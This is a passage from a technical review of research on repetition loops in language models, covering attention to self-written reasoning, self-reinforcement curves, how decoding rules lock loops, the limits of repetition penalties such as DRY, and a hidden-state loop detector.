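Bogdan and colleagues also regenerated the traces 100 times with each sentence and 100 times without it, counting only replacements that differed in meaning. Sentences that made plans or expressed doubt had large effects on the final answer. Sentences that checked earlier work had smaller effects, even though they received a lot of attention. A sentence can therefore attract later attention without changing the answer much. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses the same attention scores to identify influential sentences in traces from a 7-billion-parameter model, so it can also select sentences that have little effect on the answer.

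One comparison in the study seems relevant to authorship. Bogdan and colleagues gave the finished traces to the base version of Qwen-14B, which had not written them. The most-attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model. But the two models also differ in training, and the Llama pair showed no such difference. Bogdan and colleagues call the conclusion "somewhat tenuous" and present it as a point about reasoning models, without making any claim about authorship.

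Blocking attention to one sentence at a time gave better evidence that later text uses particular earlier sentences, by showing which later sentences changed most. In 19 of the 20 traces, the resulting map correlated positively with the map from regenerating the text. The average correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. In the binary-digits trace, blocking attention to the first decimal result strongly affected two later sentences, the one where the model decided to check its calculation and the one where it confirmed the result. The repeated additions were therefore part of a check that depended on the earlier result and eventually ended.

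### What the final answer draws on

Nie and colleagues studied attention at a different point, when a model has finished reasoning and is writing up its solution. They chose 300 questions that their smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, nearly always got right, because on harder questions a step that looks redundant may have helped. For each question, they took a correct response of median length and had three leading models label every reasoning step as essential or redundant. They kept only the steps on which all three agreed. Before this filter, agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.59 and 0.64 for the traces of the two models studied, where 1 is perfect.

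A few heads, which Nie and colleagues call key-focus heads, consistently gave essential steps more attention per token than redundant ones. Most were in the middle and later layers. The best one in their 7-billion-parameter model ranked 96% of pairs correctly, about the same as the best in the smaller model, and combining several heads barely improved the ranking.

They then used much harder competition problems. From each trace that had led to a correct answer, they deleted either the 30% of steps with the highest attention scores or the 30% with the lowest, and asked the model to write its solution from what was left. Deleting the high-scoring steps hurt performance, while deleting the low-scoring ones made little difference. This shows that the high-scoring steps matter, but it doesn't prove that the key-focus heads carry the information, because deleting a step makes it unavailable to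 every head.

These heads may work so well simply because a final solution restates the essential steps, so any head that helps copy them would attend to them. Even so, the signal is good enough to train on. Nie and colleagues used three key-focus heads to decide which steps deserved credit during reinforcement learning. Compared with the same length penalty without the attention scores, this shortened responses by 23% in the smaller model and 31% in the larger one, and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

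The key-focus heads give redundant steps less attention than essential ones, even though many redundant steps revisit material the model has already covered. This is relevant to loops because it suggests that, at least in these heads, repeating material does not automatically attract attention. If similar heads concentrated on the copies during a loop, that would be a departure from normal behaviour.

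Li and colleagues used the attention heads with the longest average reach to find individual tokens that later text attended to heavily, often definitions, intermediate results or decision points. They replaced these tokens with other likely choices and let the model continue. In 87% of trials across 70 maths problems, this changed the rest of the solution more than replacing a little-attended token did. Some of this difference is expected, because a different word at a decision point can lead to a different solution whether or not later tokens attend to it directly. The selected heads may also include some that were mostly idle, because a head that puts most of its weight on a sink at the very start of the text also has a long average reach.

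### Copying a list without getting stuck

Some tasks require the model to keep copying its own text. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) uses logic puzzles in which the model applies one rule at a time and then rewrites the full list of facts it has derived. In the paper's example, the model writes the label for this list, "# KB =", six times, and "Gary is rough" appears seven times in the reasoning. The output looks like a repetition loop, but each new list contains one more fact, and the model stops when it can answer the question.

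Nguyen and colleagues plotted the attention in the last layer of Qwen3-8B for this example and described three kinds of head:

- In an anchor head, each token attends mainly to itself. The name has nothing to do with the influential sentences that Bogdan and colleagues call thought anchors.
- In an aggregation head, many later tokens attend to a newly derived fact, such as "Gary is round".
- In a copy head, the tokens of a new copy attend to the matching tokens of the original, which makes short diagonal lines on the attention map. The head was active when the model copied "Gary is round" into its list.

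Copy heads can thus be active while the reasoning is going well. Finding them active during a loop would not, by itself, explain why the model kept copying.

The evidence for what each head does is weak because it comes from attention maps of one example. Nguyen and colleagues also strengthened the attention connection between a rule's label, such as "Rule14", and the text of that rule in anchor and copy heads. Across three models and four sets of logic problems, accuracy with their main prompt format changed by between −0.4 and +3.0 percentage points. They strengthened this connection only while the model processed the prompt, so the results provide little evidence about attention to labels that the model writes itself.

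### Do the headings themselves attract attention?

None of these studies of plans and reasoning measures attention to the tokens of a self-written heading separately. Zierstek and colleagues measured whole components, of which the header is a tiny part. Their model also could not choose its headers freely, because the software allowed only tokens that fitted a fixed template. Bogdan and colleagues averaged attention over sentences, and Nie and colleagues over longer reasoning steps. Li and colleagues scored single tokens but did not compare headings with other text.

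The closest evidence comes from the logic puzzles, where Nguyen and colleagues noticed that structural symbols, such as arrows, received much less attention than words like "Gary" and "round". If the same were true of headings, the model would attend mainly to the text beneath them. But a heading such as "Checking the result" is made of ordinary words, and one example isn't enough to show how much attention it would receive.

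Long documents with numbered chapters would be a good place to study how models attend to their own headings. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models for texts of 5 to 500 chapters and ran each request five times. Asked for 100 sections, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini produced seven on average. They also analysed attention during long outputs and linked two patterns, which they called attention collapse and attention instability, to unstable length. However, their subject was output length rather than attention to headings.

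A direct test would let the model write its own headings and compare the attention they receive with the attention ordinary text of the same length receives at the same distance. Rewording the headings while leaving everything beneath them unchanged would show whether the model uses them.

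## How each repetition changes the probability of the next

Researchers can test the feedback hypothesis by placing copies of a sentence in the context and measuring the probability the model assigns to another copy. This test uses only the model's output probabilities, so it can show whether copies make further copies more likely, but not which parts of the model are responsible.

### The self-reinforcement effect

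In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested how repeating a sentence changes the probability of its words, using a Transformer with 750 million parameters trained on Wikipedia articles. For example, in the text "I love oranges. I love oranges.", they compared the probability of the second "oranges" with that of the first. Both follow the same words within their sentence, so the difference reflects the earlier copy. They tested 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words, repeating each 100 times.

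Their main measure is the average probability of the tokens in the *n*-th repetition of a sentence with *L* tokens:

$$\mathrm{TP}_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p(x_{n,l} \mid \text{all earlier tokens})$$

A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens in each of the three sets. The average probability then rose almost steadily with each copy until it reached a ceiling. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. It occurred even in the random strings, which the model could not have memorised. Sentences that were more probable at their first appearance rose faster and reached a higher ceiling.

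This suggests how greedy decoding gets into loops. It always takes the most probable token, so its sentences tend to have high probabilities even before they are repeated, and the probability of such sentences rises fastest with repetition. By contrast, only 0.02% of the human-written sentences in the Wikipedia corpus repeat the one before.

A year earlier, Zhang, Sun and colleagues had observed this rise in probability in loops that a model wrote itself (*Improving Diversity of Neural Text Generation via Inverse Probability Weighting*, 2021). They had GPT-2 continue the line "She walks in beauty" 5,000 times with top-p sampling. In the first round of the loop they show in detail, several alternatives to "She" and "walks" also had substantial probability. By the third round, "in" and "beauty" had almost all the probability at their positions.

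Loops that a model writes itself are a biased sample. Zhang and colleagues tracked words that appeared more than 30 times within 200 tokens, and a word seldom appears that often unless its probability is already high. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating every sentence 100 times, whether or not the model would have repeated it. They also found the rise in probability in a loop their own model had written.

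### Why word pairs are not enough

An earlier theory explained repetition without any memory of previous copies. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, approximated a text generator by a Markov chain, in which each word depends only on the word before it. A matrix *B* holds the probability of each word following each other word. They defined the average repetition probability as

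$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\frac{B^{2k}}{\zeta^k n^k}\right)$$

where *n* is the size of the vocabulary and *ζn* is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The trace, written tr, adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The diagonal of *B* to the power *k* gives the probability of returning to a word after *k* steps, and the power 2*k* allows for going round twice. The denominator adjusts for the number of possible paths.

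One of Fu and colleagues' upper bounds on *R* grows when many words lead to the same next word with high probability, which they call high inflow. If half the vocabulary tends to lead to "of", a text soon returns to "of" and may then repeat the words that followed it. Fu and colleagues reduced inflow by merging common pairs, such as "involved in", into single tokens. Under temperature sampling, this reduced the share of words that repeated a recent word from 25% to 18%. But their sample output from the improved model still contains four nearly identical sentences about a battalion.

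Xu and colleagues objected to treating a language model as a Markov chain, because the model's next word depends on far more than the last one. In a Markov chain, if the probability of one more copy of a sentence is 0.3, it is still 0.3 after a hundred copies. The reinforcement curve would therefore be flat, but the measured curves rise.

Fu and colleagues extended their theory to real models by treating the models' departures from a Markov chain as small random disturbances that average to zero. Reinforcement breaks this assumption because it pushes the probabilities of repeated words upward. High inflow may help explain why a text first returns to a word, but not why each further copy becomes more likely.

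### Two hundred copies

Chen and Wang made the same measurement on eleven chat and reasoning models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and DeepSeek families. They used 150 English sentences from Wikipedia, 150 Chinese ones and 22 handwritten items, such as lines of dialogue or code, and repeated each up to 200 times.

The curves show log-odds, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the probability of the token that continues the loop. Log-odds make probabilities close to 1 easier to compare. A probability of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.2, 0.99 has 4.6 and 0.999 has 6.9.

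The curves rose steeply over the first few copies, and most then kept rising slowly. After 200 copies, the median log-odds ranged from 6 in Llama-3.2-3B to 18 in Gemma-2-9B. Log-odds of 6 give the loop token a probability of 0.9975, while log-odds of 18 leave about a one in 66 million chance of any other token.

But a loop can end at any token, so its least certain tokens matter more than the median token. After 200 copies, the median chance of leaving the loop during the next copy was about 10% in Llama-3.2-3B and about 0.016% in Qwen3-8B.

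### How long a loop survives

As long as a loop continues, each next context is known in advance, because it is the old text plus one more token of the loop. Chen and Wang could therefore calculate the probability of survival by multiplying the probabilities along the loop. For a span of *L* tokens, the probability of completing the next copy after *n* copies is

$$Q_n = \prod_{l=1}^{L} q_{n,l}$$

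and the probability that a loop with *k* copies produces at least *m* more is

$$P(T_k \ge m) = \prod_{j=k}^{k+m-1} Q_j$$

Here *q* is the probability after the decoding rule has been applied, so the formula covers any way of choosing tokens.

Suppose the span has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99 under pure sampling, which draws from the model's probabilities without discarding any tokens. The probability of one more copy is 0.99²⁰, or 0.82. If that probability stays constant, the expected number of further copies is 0.82 / 0.18, or about 4.5, and the chance of ten more is 13%. If reinforcement raises each token's probability by 0.9 percentage points, to 0.999, the expected number grows to about 50, eleven times as many.

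Pure sampling always leaves some chance of escape, but a loop can still go on forever if that chance shrinks fast enough for the escape probabilities of all the copies to add up to a finite number. If the probability of leaving at copy *j* were 1/*j*, every loop would eventually end. If it were 1/*j*² from the second copy onwards, half of all loops would never end. The distinction hardly matters for a model with a limit of 3,000 tokens, because a loop with a very small chance of escape at each copy will usually reach the limit anyway.

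### When the way out disappears

With top-p sampling at 0.9, the same 20-token loop cannot end. Each loop token has a probability of 0.99, so it reaches the threshold alone and top-p discards all the others. The probability of another copy is 1 instead of 0.82. Chen and Wang proved when such a lock occurs:

- Pure sampling never locks.
- Top-p with a threshold above one half locks a position exactly when the loop token's probability is at least the threshold.
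- Greedy decoding locks a position when the loop token is more probable than its strongest rival. A probability of 0.3 is enough if every other token has less.

The researchers compared their lock criteria with the actual candidates at about 160,000 positions in each of four models and found no mismatch.

A loop is inescapable only if all its positions lock. Suppose one of the 20 tokens has a probability of 0.85 and the next most likely token at that position has 0.05. Top-p at 0.9 keeps both, so the loop can still end, but it continues with probability 0.85 / 0.90, or 0.94. The expected number of further copies is 17, compared with 2.4 under pure sampling.

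In the measurements, the median token was above the threshold from the first repetition. It took 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model, for half the sentences to have every position locked. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the tested spans were locked throughout the last ten copies. Applying a temperature of 0.7 before top-p made the final lock happen sooner in all eleven models. Fu and colleagues had partly anticipated this result, arguing that discarding unlikely tokens at a fixed temperature can make repetition worse.

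### Getting in and staying in

Survival calculations start with a loop that already exists. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, separate the risk of entering a loop from the probability of staying in it:

$$P(\text{long loop}) \le \mathcal{R}_T \cdot \bar{\rho}^{\,\ell}$$

Here *R* is the probability of entering within *T* tokens, *ρ* is the highest probability of staying for one more step, and *ℓ* is the number of steps before the output counts as a loop. When *ℓ* is 100, lowering *ρ* from 0.99 to 0.98 cuts the second factor, *ρ^ℓ*, from 0.37 to 0.13. A lock is the extreme case in which *ρ* equals 1 because no alternative is left among the candidates.

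Lee and colleagues tested how easily a model can avoid a loop at its start. They generated 1,000 texts with a Llama model and defined a loop's onset as the earliest point where the dominant phrase began to recur in an unbroken run. They replaced two tokens at the onset with other likely choices and let the model continue. The share of looping texts fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under sampling.

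The result for sampling probably overstates the effect, because some of those texts would have avoided the loop if sampled again, even without the change. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so the change in two tokens must have caused the drop there. Changing two tokens can therefore determine whether a text enters a loop, even though the reinforcement curves show that loops are hard to leave later.

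### A word in a new sentence

Repeating a word can raise or lower its probability, depending on where the word would appear next. *When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) measured a noun's probability at two places after up to 30 copies of it. Directly after the repeated block, the probability rose and levelled off after about 20 copies in the three models tested there. In a new sentence after the block, it rose at first and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probability in the new sentence peaked at 0.223 with three copies and dropped to 0.065 with 30. In all 13 models, the probability fell from its peak, by an average of 14% to 73% per word depending on the model.

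In a verbatim loop, the words before each token match those in the earlier copies, whereas Wang's new sentence had no earlier copy to match. Semantic loops also change the wording, so the steep curves for exact copies may not apply to them.

Wang also found that as the number of copies grew, each copy received less attention, while the block as a whole received more in the language models that generate text from left to right. An attention head with a constant preference for the repeated word would also produce this pattern.

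### Lists, tables and records

Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B looped more often on structured prompts than on prose prompts. The structured prompts asked for lists, tables, logs, dialogue and JSON, a data format made of field names and values. When Chen and Wang gave the same 24 prompts to three other models, the share of outputs with loops ranged from 1% in Gemma-2-9B to 34% in Phi-4-mini.

Reinforcement may explain why models fall into loops when writing tables or JSON. Every record repeats the same field names and punctuation, so after ten correct records the context already contains ten copies of them. These tokens are also very predictable, and Xu and colleagues found that predictable sentences reinforce themselves fastest. The model still has to choose new values for each record, and if it reuses one complete record, it can begin repeating that whole record.

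Structured output alone does not seem to be enough to cause loops. Chen and Wang wrote a second set of 24 prompts, which asked for JSON, CSV files and tables with 24 to 64 records and stated rules that determined every value. With default settings, Llama-3.1-8B looped in none of its 360 outputs, compared with 58 of 360 on the earlier structured prompts. Qwen3-4B looped once, although it produced no answer within the limit in almost a quarter of its attempts.

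These two sets of prompts differ in several ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Structure may be most likely to cause a loop when the model also has no definite next item to write. In the constellation list that Lazaridis and colleagues collected, the model had 41 more numbered entries to fill, and it wrote Volans for each one.

### Why many penalties fail

The usual remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. If software subtracts *d* from the loop token's logit before top-p with threshold *π*, a lock is certain to remain whenever

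$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - d \ge \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

With *π* at 0.9, the right side is 2.2. Under a penalty of 3, any token with a probability of at least 0.9945 therefore stays locked, and reinforcement often pushes loop tokens above that. To guarantee that the model can leave the loop, the penalty has to outgrow the model's preference for it.

A presence penalty subtracts the same amount however often a token has appeared. At a strength of 1, it left 77% to 100% of spans locked in ten of the eleven models that Chen and Wang tested, and 19% in the other, Gemma-2-2B. A frequency penalty increases with every occurrence. When it covered the full text, no span was still locked in the last ten copies. When it covered only the last 64 tokens, it stopped growing, and 56% to 99% of spans stayed locked in the same ten models.

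The frequency penalty also lowers the probability of tokens that the text needs. A mild penalty over 4,096 tokens reduced the share of requested items that Llama-3.1-8B produced in structured outputs from 66% to 43%.

Another common penalty divides the logit of a token that has already appeared by a constant *θ* if the logit is positive, and multiplies it by *θ* if it is negative. Its flaw is less obvious: the effect depends on where zero falls among the logits. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, points out that this zero point is arbitrary, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

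Suppose a closing bracket that has already appeared has a logit of 20, and a token that has not yet appeared has a logit of 18. With *θ* at 1.3, the penalty lowers the bracket's logit to 15.4, below the other token's 18. If all logits were 19 lower, the bracket's would fall only from 1 to 0.77, still above the other token's −1. The original probabilities are the same in both cases, but the penalty changes which token is more likely only in the first.

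Hollows compared runs in which every logit was 5 higher or 5 lower. With the repetition penalty at 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the tokens differed under greedy decoding, mostly because an early change altered the rest of the text. The same setting reduced one coding model's share of valid JSON outputs from 97% to 23%, because JSON requires the brackets, commas and quotation marks that the penalty suppresses.

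### DRY and its blind spot

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalises only tokens that would extend an exact repetition. For each candidate, it finds the longest earlier passage that matches the end of the current text and was followed by that candidate. If the match has *M* tokens and *M* is at least the allowed length *a*, DRY subtracts

$$d = \lambda\, b^{M-a}$$

from the candidate's logit. The usual settings are 0.8 for *λ*, 1.75 for *b* and 2 for *a*. If a text already contains "the cat sat on the mat" and now reads "the cat sat on the", the match is five words long. With one token per word, "mat" gets a penalty of 4.3.

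*Don't Repeat Yourself* reports that, in tests on three models, DRY reduced the share of tokens extending an earlier match of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. Changing logits just as often without looking for matches left the share at 12.1%, so the reduction came from targeting copied passages rather than from disturbing the output.

DRY protects formatting with sequence breakers, which by default are the newline, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. A match cannot cross a breaker, and DRY never penalises breakers. When the researchers removed this protection, unwanted penalties on structural tokens became more than 23 times as frequent.

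Chen and Wang showed that the breakers also limit the penalty. Suppose the longest run between breakers in a loop has *g* tokens. The match can contain at most *g* − 1 tokens, since the token being penalised is part of the run too. The penalty therefore cannot exceed

$$D_g = \lambda\, b^{g-1-a}$$

however many times the loop repeats. It reaches at most 4.3 for runs of six tokens and 13.1 for runs of eight. With top-p at 0.9, this leaves a position locked if its log-odds reach 6.5 or 15.3 respectively. After 200 copies, the median log-odds passed the lower value in ten of the eleven models and the higher value in two. JSON records are especially exposed because they are full of quotation marks and colons.

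To test the limit, the researchers took 40 sentences per model and inserted a colon after every *g* tokens. Of the spans that were locked under top-p alone, 61% stayed locked under DRY when *g* was six, but only 0.2% did when *g* was eight. DRY unlocked all 2,843 spans when the colons were replaced with semicolons, which are not breakers, so the extra punctuation alone doesn't explain the result.

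The same limit appeared when six models generated text freely with DRY switched on. All 199 remaining loops had runs of at most seven tokens. In four of these tests, the number of loops with runs of five tokens or fewer rose from 70 to 83, so DRY may have shifted some outputs from one kind of loop to another. Removing the breakers eliminated loops on structured prompts in the two models tested, but lowered the share of valid JSON from 31% to 18% in Qwen3-4B and from 27% to 11% in Llama-3.1-8B.

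### Counting copies instead of measuring them

Breakers limit the length of a match, but not how often a passage has occurred. Chen and Wang therefore added a count term. For each candidate, the program counts the earlier places where the same 24 tokens came before the same next token, ignoring breakers. Once this count *c* reaches 2, the penalty is

$$d_{\mathrm{count}} = 0.8 \times 3^{\,c-2}$$

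The count term starts at 0.8 and grows to 2.4, 7.2 and 21.6 as the count rises. The combined method uses the larger of DRY's penalty and the count term. In a test of 1,800 structured outputs from five models, it reduced the number of outputs with loops from 167 under DRY to 34. The number of loops that reached the length limit fell from 150 to 0.

The penalties can also damage reasoning. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems.

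| Model and test | Default | DRY | DRY with count term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% | 39.4% |

DRY causes these losses because it penalises short matches, and derivations constantly reuse expressions. In one problem, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its answer. In other cases, it ran out of tokens. When the researchers used only the count term, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the default on all four tests, and only one of the 1,800 structured outputs looped until it reached the token limit.

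Using the count term alone reduced the number of exact-repetition requests the two models completed, from 126 and 120 of 160 under default settings to 76 and 62. Four of the five models also produced fewer of the requested list items with the count term than with DRY.

*Don't Repeat Yourself* reports that DRY did not lower the GSM8K score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model when it checked only the previous 1,024 tokens. Chen and Wang used the same range on MATH-500 and found that Qwen3-4B regained 5 points but remained 9.2 points below its default score, while Llama-3.1-8B's score hardly changed. Larger models may lose less accuracy with DRY, but the two studies can't establish this because they tested different models.

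These losses fit what Nguyen and colleagues saw in logic puzzles, where a model has to copy its own list of facts to reach the right answer. Many matches in a row are a better sign of a loop than a single long match, which may be a necessary step in a derivation.

### Does it matter who wrote the copies?

Chen and Wang based their reinforcement curves mostly on Wikipedia sentences and put the repeated copies in the context themselves. The curves therefore show that reinforcement can occur even when the model didn't write the repeated text. Chen and Wang don't stress this, although it bears directly on the feedback hypothesis. Xu and colleagues' results with random strings support the same conclusion.

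*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested two models that listen and speak at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often each model repeated it over the next 20 seconds. The more times they inserted the word, the more often both models repeated it.

Models may learn the effect from human writing. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) analysed 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. Some of this increase may come from common words, which are frequent in any passage. Human texts rarely repeat whole sentences in a row, so a model that keeps doing so has extended the pattern well beyond its training examples.

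Authorship could still have an indirect effect, because text chosen by greedy decoding is unusually predictable to the model that wrote it, and the probability of predictable sentences rises faster with repetition. To test whether authorship matters beyond this, researchers would need to compare human-written sentences with the model's own sentences at the same initial probability. They would also need to vary the chat role markers, because Chen and Wang's repeated spans came directly after a start marker and had no role labels.

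Chen and Wang mention induction heads as the usual explanation for the rising curves, but they did not measure attention. The curves show that copies make further copies more probable, regardless of which mechanism causes the increase.

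## Attention recorded before and during loops

When GPT-2 writes the same sentence twice in a row, it attends to the prompt in nearly the same way both times. In *On-the-Fly Attention Modulation for Neural Generation*, Dong, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) the first five sentences of a story and had it write five more with greedy decoding. About 35% of the new sentences exactly repeated the one before. They measured how much the model's average attention to each prompt sentence changed from one new sentence to the next. The change was far smaller when the second sentence repeated the first.

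One would expect this whatever caused the repetition. The same words produce nearly the same queries, so a head that attends to the prompt while the model generates a sentence will attend to it in much the same way when the model repeats that sentence. Dong and colleagues claim only a correlation.

They also tried to reduce repetition by changing the attention. In a range of middle and late layers, they raised the attention scores of sentences that had recently received little attention. The share of repeated sentences fell from 35.4% to 17.5%, and human judges found the stories more fluent and more interesting. But they didn't compare their adjustment with an arbitrary one of the same size, so whether the direction of the change mattered is unclear. They also measured only attention to the prompt, which is little evidence of how the model attends to its own text.

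### Problems that make reasoning models loop

The most detailed recordings of attention during loops come from reasoning models. To produce loops reliably, Duan and colleagues used GPT-5 to write 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require long arithmetic: square roots, long division and Newton's method, which finds roots by repeated approximation. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, path planning, and logic problems in which people deduce hidden numbers over many rounds. Every prompt includes an instruction not to skip steps. The benchmark is labeled LoopBench (Duan) here because an unrelated benchmark, LoopBench (Xu), has the same name.

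Duan and colleagues counted two kinds of verbatim loop. In a numerical loop, a group of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens in total. In a statement loop, one or more sentences keep repeating. For some of the open models, the table gives the share of the 700 problems on which each model looped. All runs used a mild repetition penalty, and the number of candidate tokens kept varied slightly between temperature settings.

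| Model | Numerical loops, temperature 0.6 | Statement loops, temperature 0.6 | All loops, temperature 0.1 | All loops, temperature 0.6 | All loops, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 17% | 45% | 92% | 62% | 19% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (reasoning) | 19% | 37% | 76% | 56% | 15% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (reasoning) | 28% | 13% | 53% | 41% | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 19% | 10% | 36% | 29% | 11% |
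| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning) | 14% | 9% | 62% | 22% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (base) | 21% | 2% | 42% | 22% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (instruction-tuned) | 18% | 3% | 47% | 21% | 21% |

Closed models looped less often. With reasoning on and default settings, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of the problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the leading models loop today. The problems are also unusually likely to cause loops. On 200 graduate-level questions from other subjects, no model looped on more than 7.5% at a temperature of 0.6.

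Statement loops mainly affected reasoning models. At a temperature of 0.6, they occurred in 4% to 45% of outputs from the open reasoning models, but in less than 3% of outputs from the base and instruction-tuned models. Raising the temperature to 1, which makes sampling more random, cut statement loops in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 45% to 4%, but numerical loops only from 17% to 15%. The same change increased numerical loops in Phi-4-reasoning from 28% to 39%.

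Some of the numerical loops may not be failures of the same kind. In one sample problem, the model has to give the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, which meets the definition of a loop if the model writes one digit per token. In another, the model has to write 1/193 to 250 places, and the decimals of 1/193 repeat every 192 digits. A model that copies the cycle correctly but loses count will also appear to be stuck. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that calculations often require repeated digits, and they built their detector for statement loops only.

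### Inside the loop

Duan and colleagues mark the start of a loop where verbatim repetition begins. At that point in the traces they plot, the entropy of the next-token distribution drops towards zero as the most likely token takes nearly all the probability. This fits the reinforcement curves, which rise most steeply over the first few copies.

The model's internal vectors also nearly stop changing from one cycle to the next. The researchers took a token that recurs in every cycle, such as "But" at the start of a paragraph, and compared its vector with the one from the previous cycle. After several cycles, the cosine similarity was close to 1, meaning the vectors pointed in almost the same direction. Simple classifiers using these vectors could tell looping from normal text with at least 95% accuracy in every model tested.

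Duan and colleagues call this a state collapse, but the term probably describes the loop rather than explaining it. By the fifth cycle, "But" follows hundreds of tokens identical to the ones before the previous "But". Almost any language model would compute nearly the same vector from such similar inputs.

In both models that Duan and colleagues examined closely, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B, attention was highest on the sinks at the start of the context and on the latest tokens, forming a V when plotted against position. They argue that this pattern is harmless in normal text but keeps the model looping once the latest tokens are repetitive. They also show that attention to the repeated text rises as the loop continues.

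Such a rise would occur even if the model always distributed its attention across positions in the same way, because the loop fills more and more of the context, starting with the latest tokens. If the latest 128 tokens always get 40% of the attention, the loop's share reaches 40% as soon as it has run for 128 tokens. Leaving out the latest 128 tokens, as Duan and colleagues do in one comparison, doesn't remove the problem, because the older repeated text also grows with every cycle.

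Wang saw the same rise when the copies were in the prompt rather than written by the model. For this measurement, Duan and colleagues don't report the attention per repeated token or a comparison with normal text of the same length, so the rising curve isn't evidence for the V-shaped pattern. The pattern is still a plausible account of how a loop continues.

Copying leaves a more specific trace in attention than a rising share. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023), a model's input contained the same passage several times. During the third occurrence, induction heads attended to positions 64 and 129 tokens back, where the next word of the passage stood in the two earlier copies. A general bias toward recent text would not produce two peaks at those distances. The experimenters supplied the text, so this kind of attention doesn't depend on the model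 having written the copies.

The attention maps from loops look less tidy. Those in *LoopGuard* show narrow vertical stripes over a short repeated stretch at the end, whereas literal copying should produce diagonal lines. In the failed chapter that Zierstek and colleagues plotted, attention kept returning to earlier parts of the book. These examples may come from different kinds of attention head, so they don't rule out copying, but they make it hard to treat one attention pattern as the signature of a loop.

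### Hesitation before the repetition

Changes that come before the first verbatim copy are more interesting, because no verbatim loop is yet taking up a growing share of the context. To look for such changes, Duan and colleagues averaged the final-layer vectors of each sentence and sorted the sentences of a trace into 200 clusters. In the traces they plot, the model began to cycle through the same few clusters well before it repeated any sentence word for word, and they conclude that semantic loops come before verbatim ones.

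The clusters do not fully support this. One contains both "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem", and others mix doubts about quite different steps. Sentences may share a cluster because they express hesitation in a similar way, even if the ideas differ, so a model could cycle through these clusters while still trying new approaches. The examples in which the model also retries the same assignments are better evidence of a semantic loop.

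Duan and colleagues then examined words such as "But", "Wait", "Alternatively" and "However", which often open a sentence where the reasoning could go in several directions. They compared 50 looping traces with 50 others. In the looping traces, they took measurements in a fixed window just before the verbatim repetition, in another just after it began, and in the earlier reasoning. Both the number of these words and their share of attention peaked just before the repetition. They excluded sinks and the latest 128 tokens from the attention measurements, so neither sinks nor recency accounts for the peak in attention.

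Duan and colleagues conclude from this that the words monopolise the model's attention and cause the loop. But the words' counts rise along with the attention, so the total could grow even if each occurrence receives the same weight as before. Attention per occurrence would distinguish the two explanations, but they report only the total.

The hesitation words may also become frequent simply because a model writes them when it has no way forward, and attention to them may be a side effect. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-32B finds two valid solutions to a puzzle about twelve people. Since such puzzles usually have one, it infers that it must have made a mistake, looks for it, finds nothing and starts again. Eventually it repeats the same paragraph verbatim. One could test this explanation by comparing looping traces with non-looping ones that contain just as many hesitation words and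 come from equally difficult problems.

The finding still matters for the feedback hypothesis. If a model is already repeating the same reasoning in different words before the loop, its failure to solve the problem could start the loop, and copying could keep it going once the wording stops changing. This account would also help explain why statement loops are common in reasoning models, which learn to question and redo their own work.

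### A detector that reads hidden states

Duan and colleagues also used the early changes to predict statement loops. Their detector does not measure attention. It reads the final-layer vectors, averages them over sentence *i*, and uses a linear classifier trained on looping and normal text to turn the average into a score *x*. It then adds up the scores with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

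$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

The reference value *r* is the mean score in normal traces. A single suspicious sentence raises the sum a little, and normal sentences bring it back down. The detector sounds an alarm only if the sum stays above a threshold for three to five sentences in a row, depending on the model.

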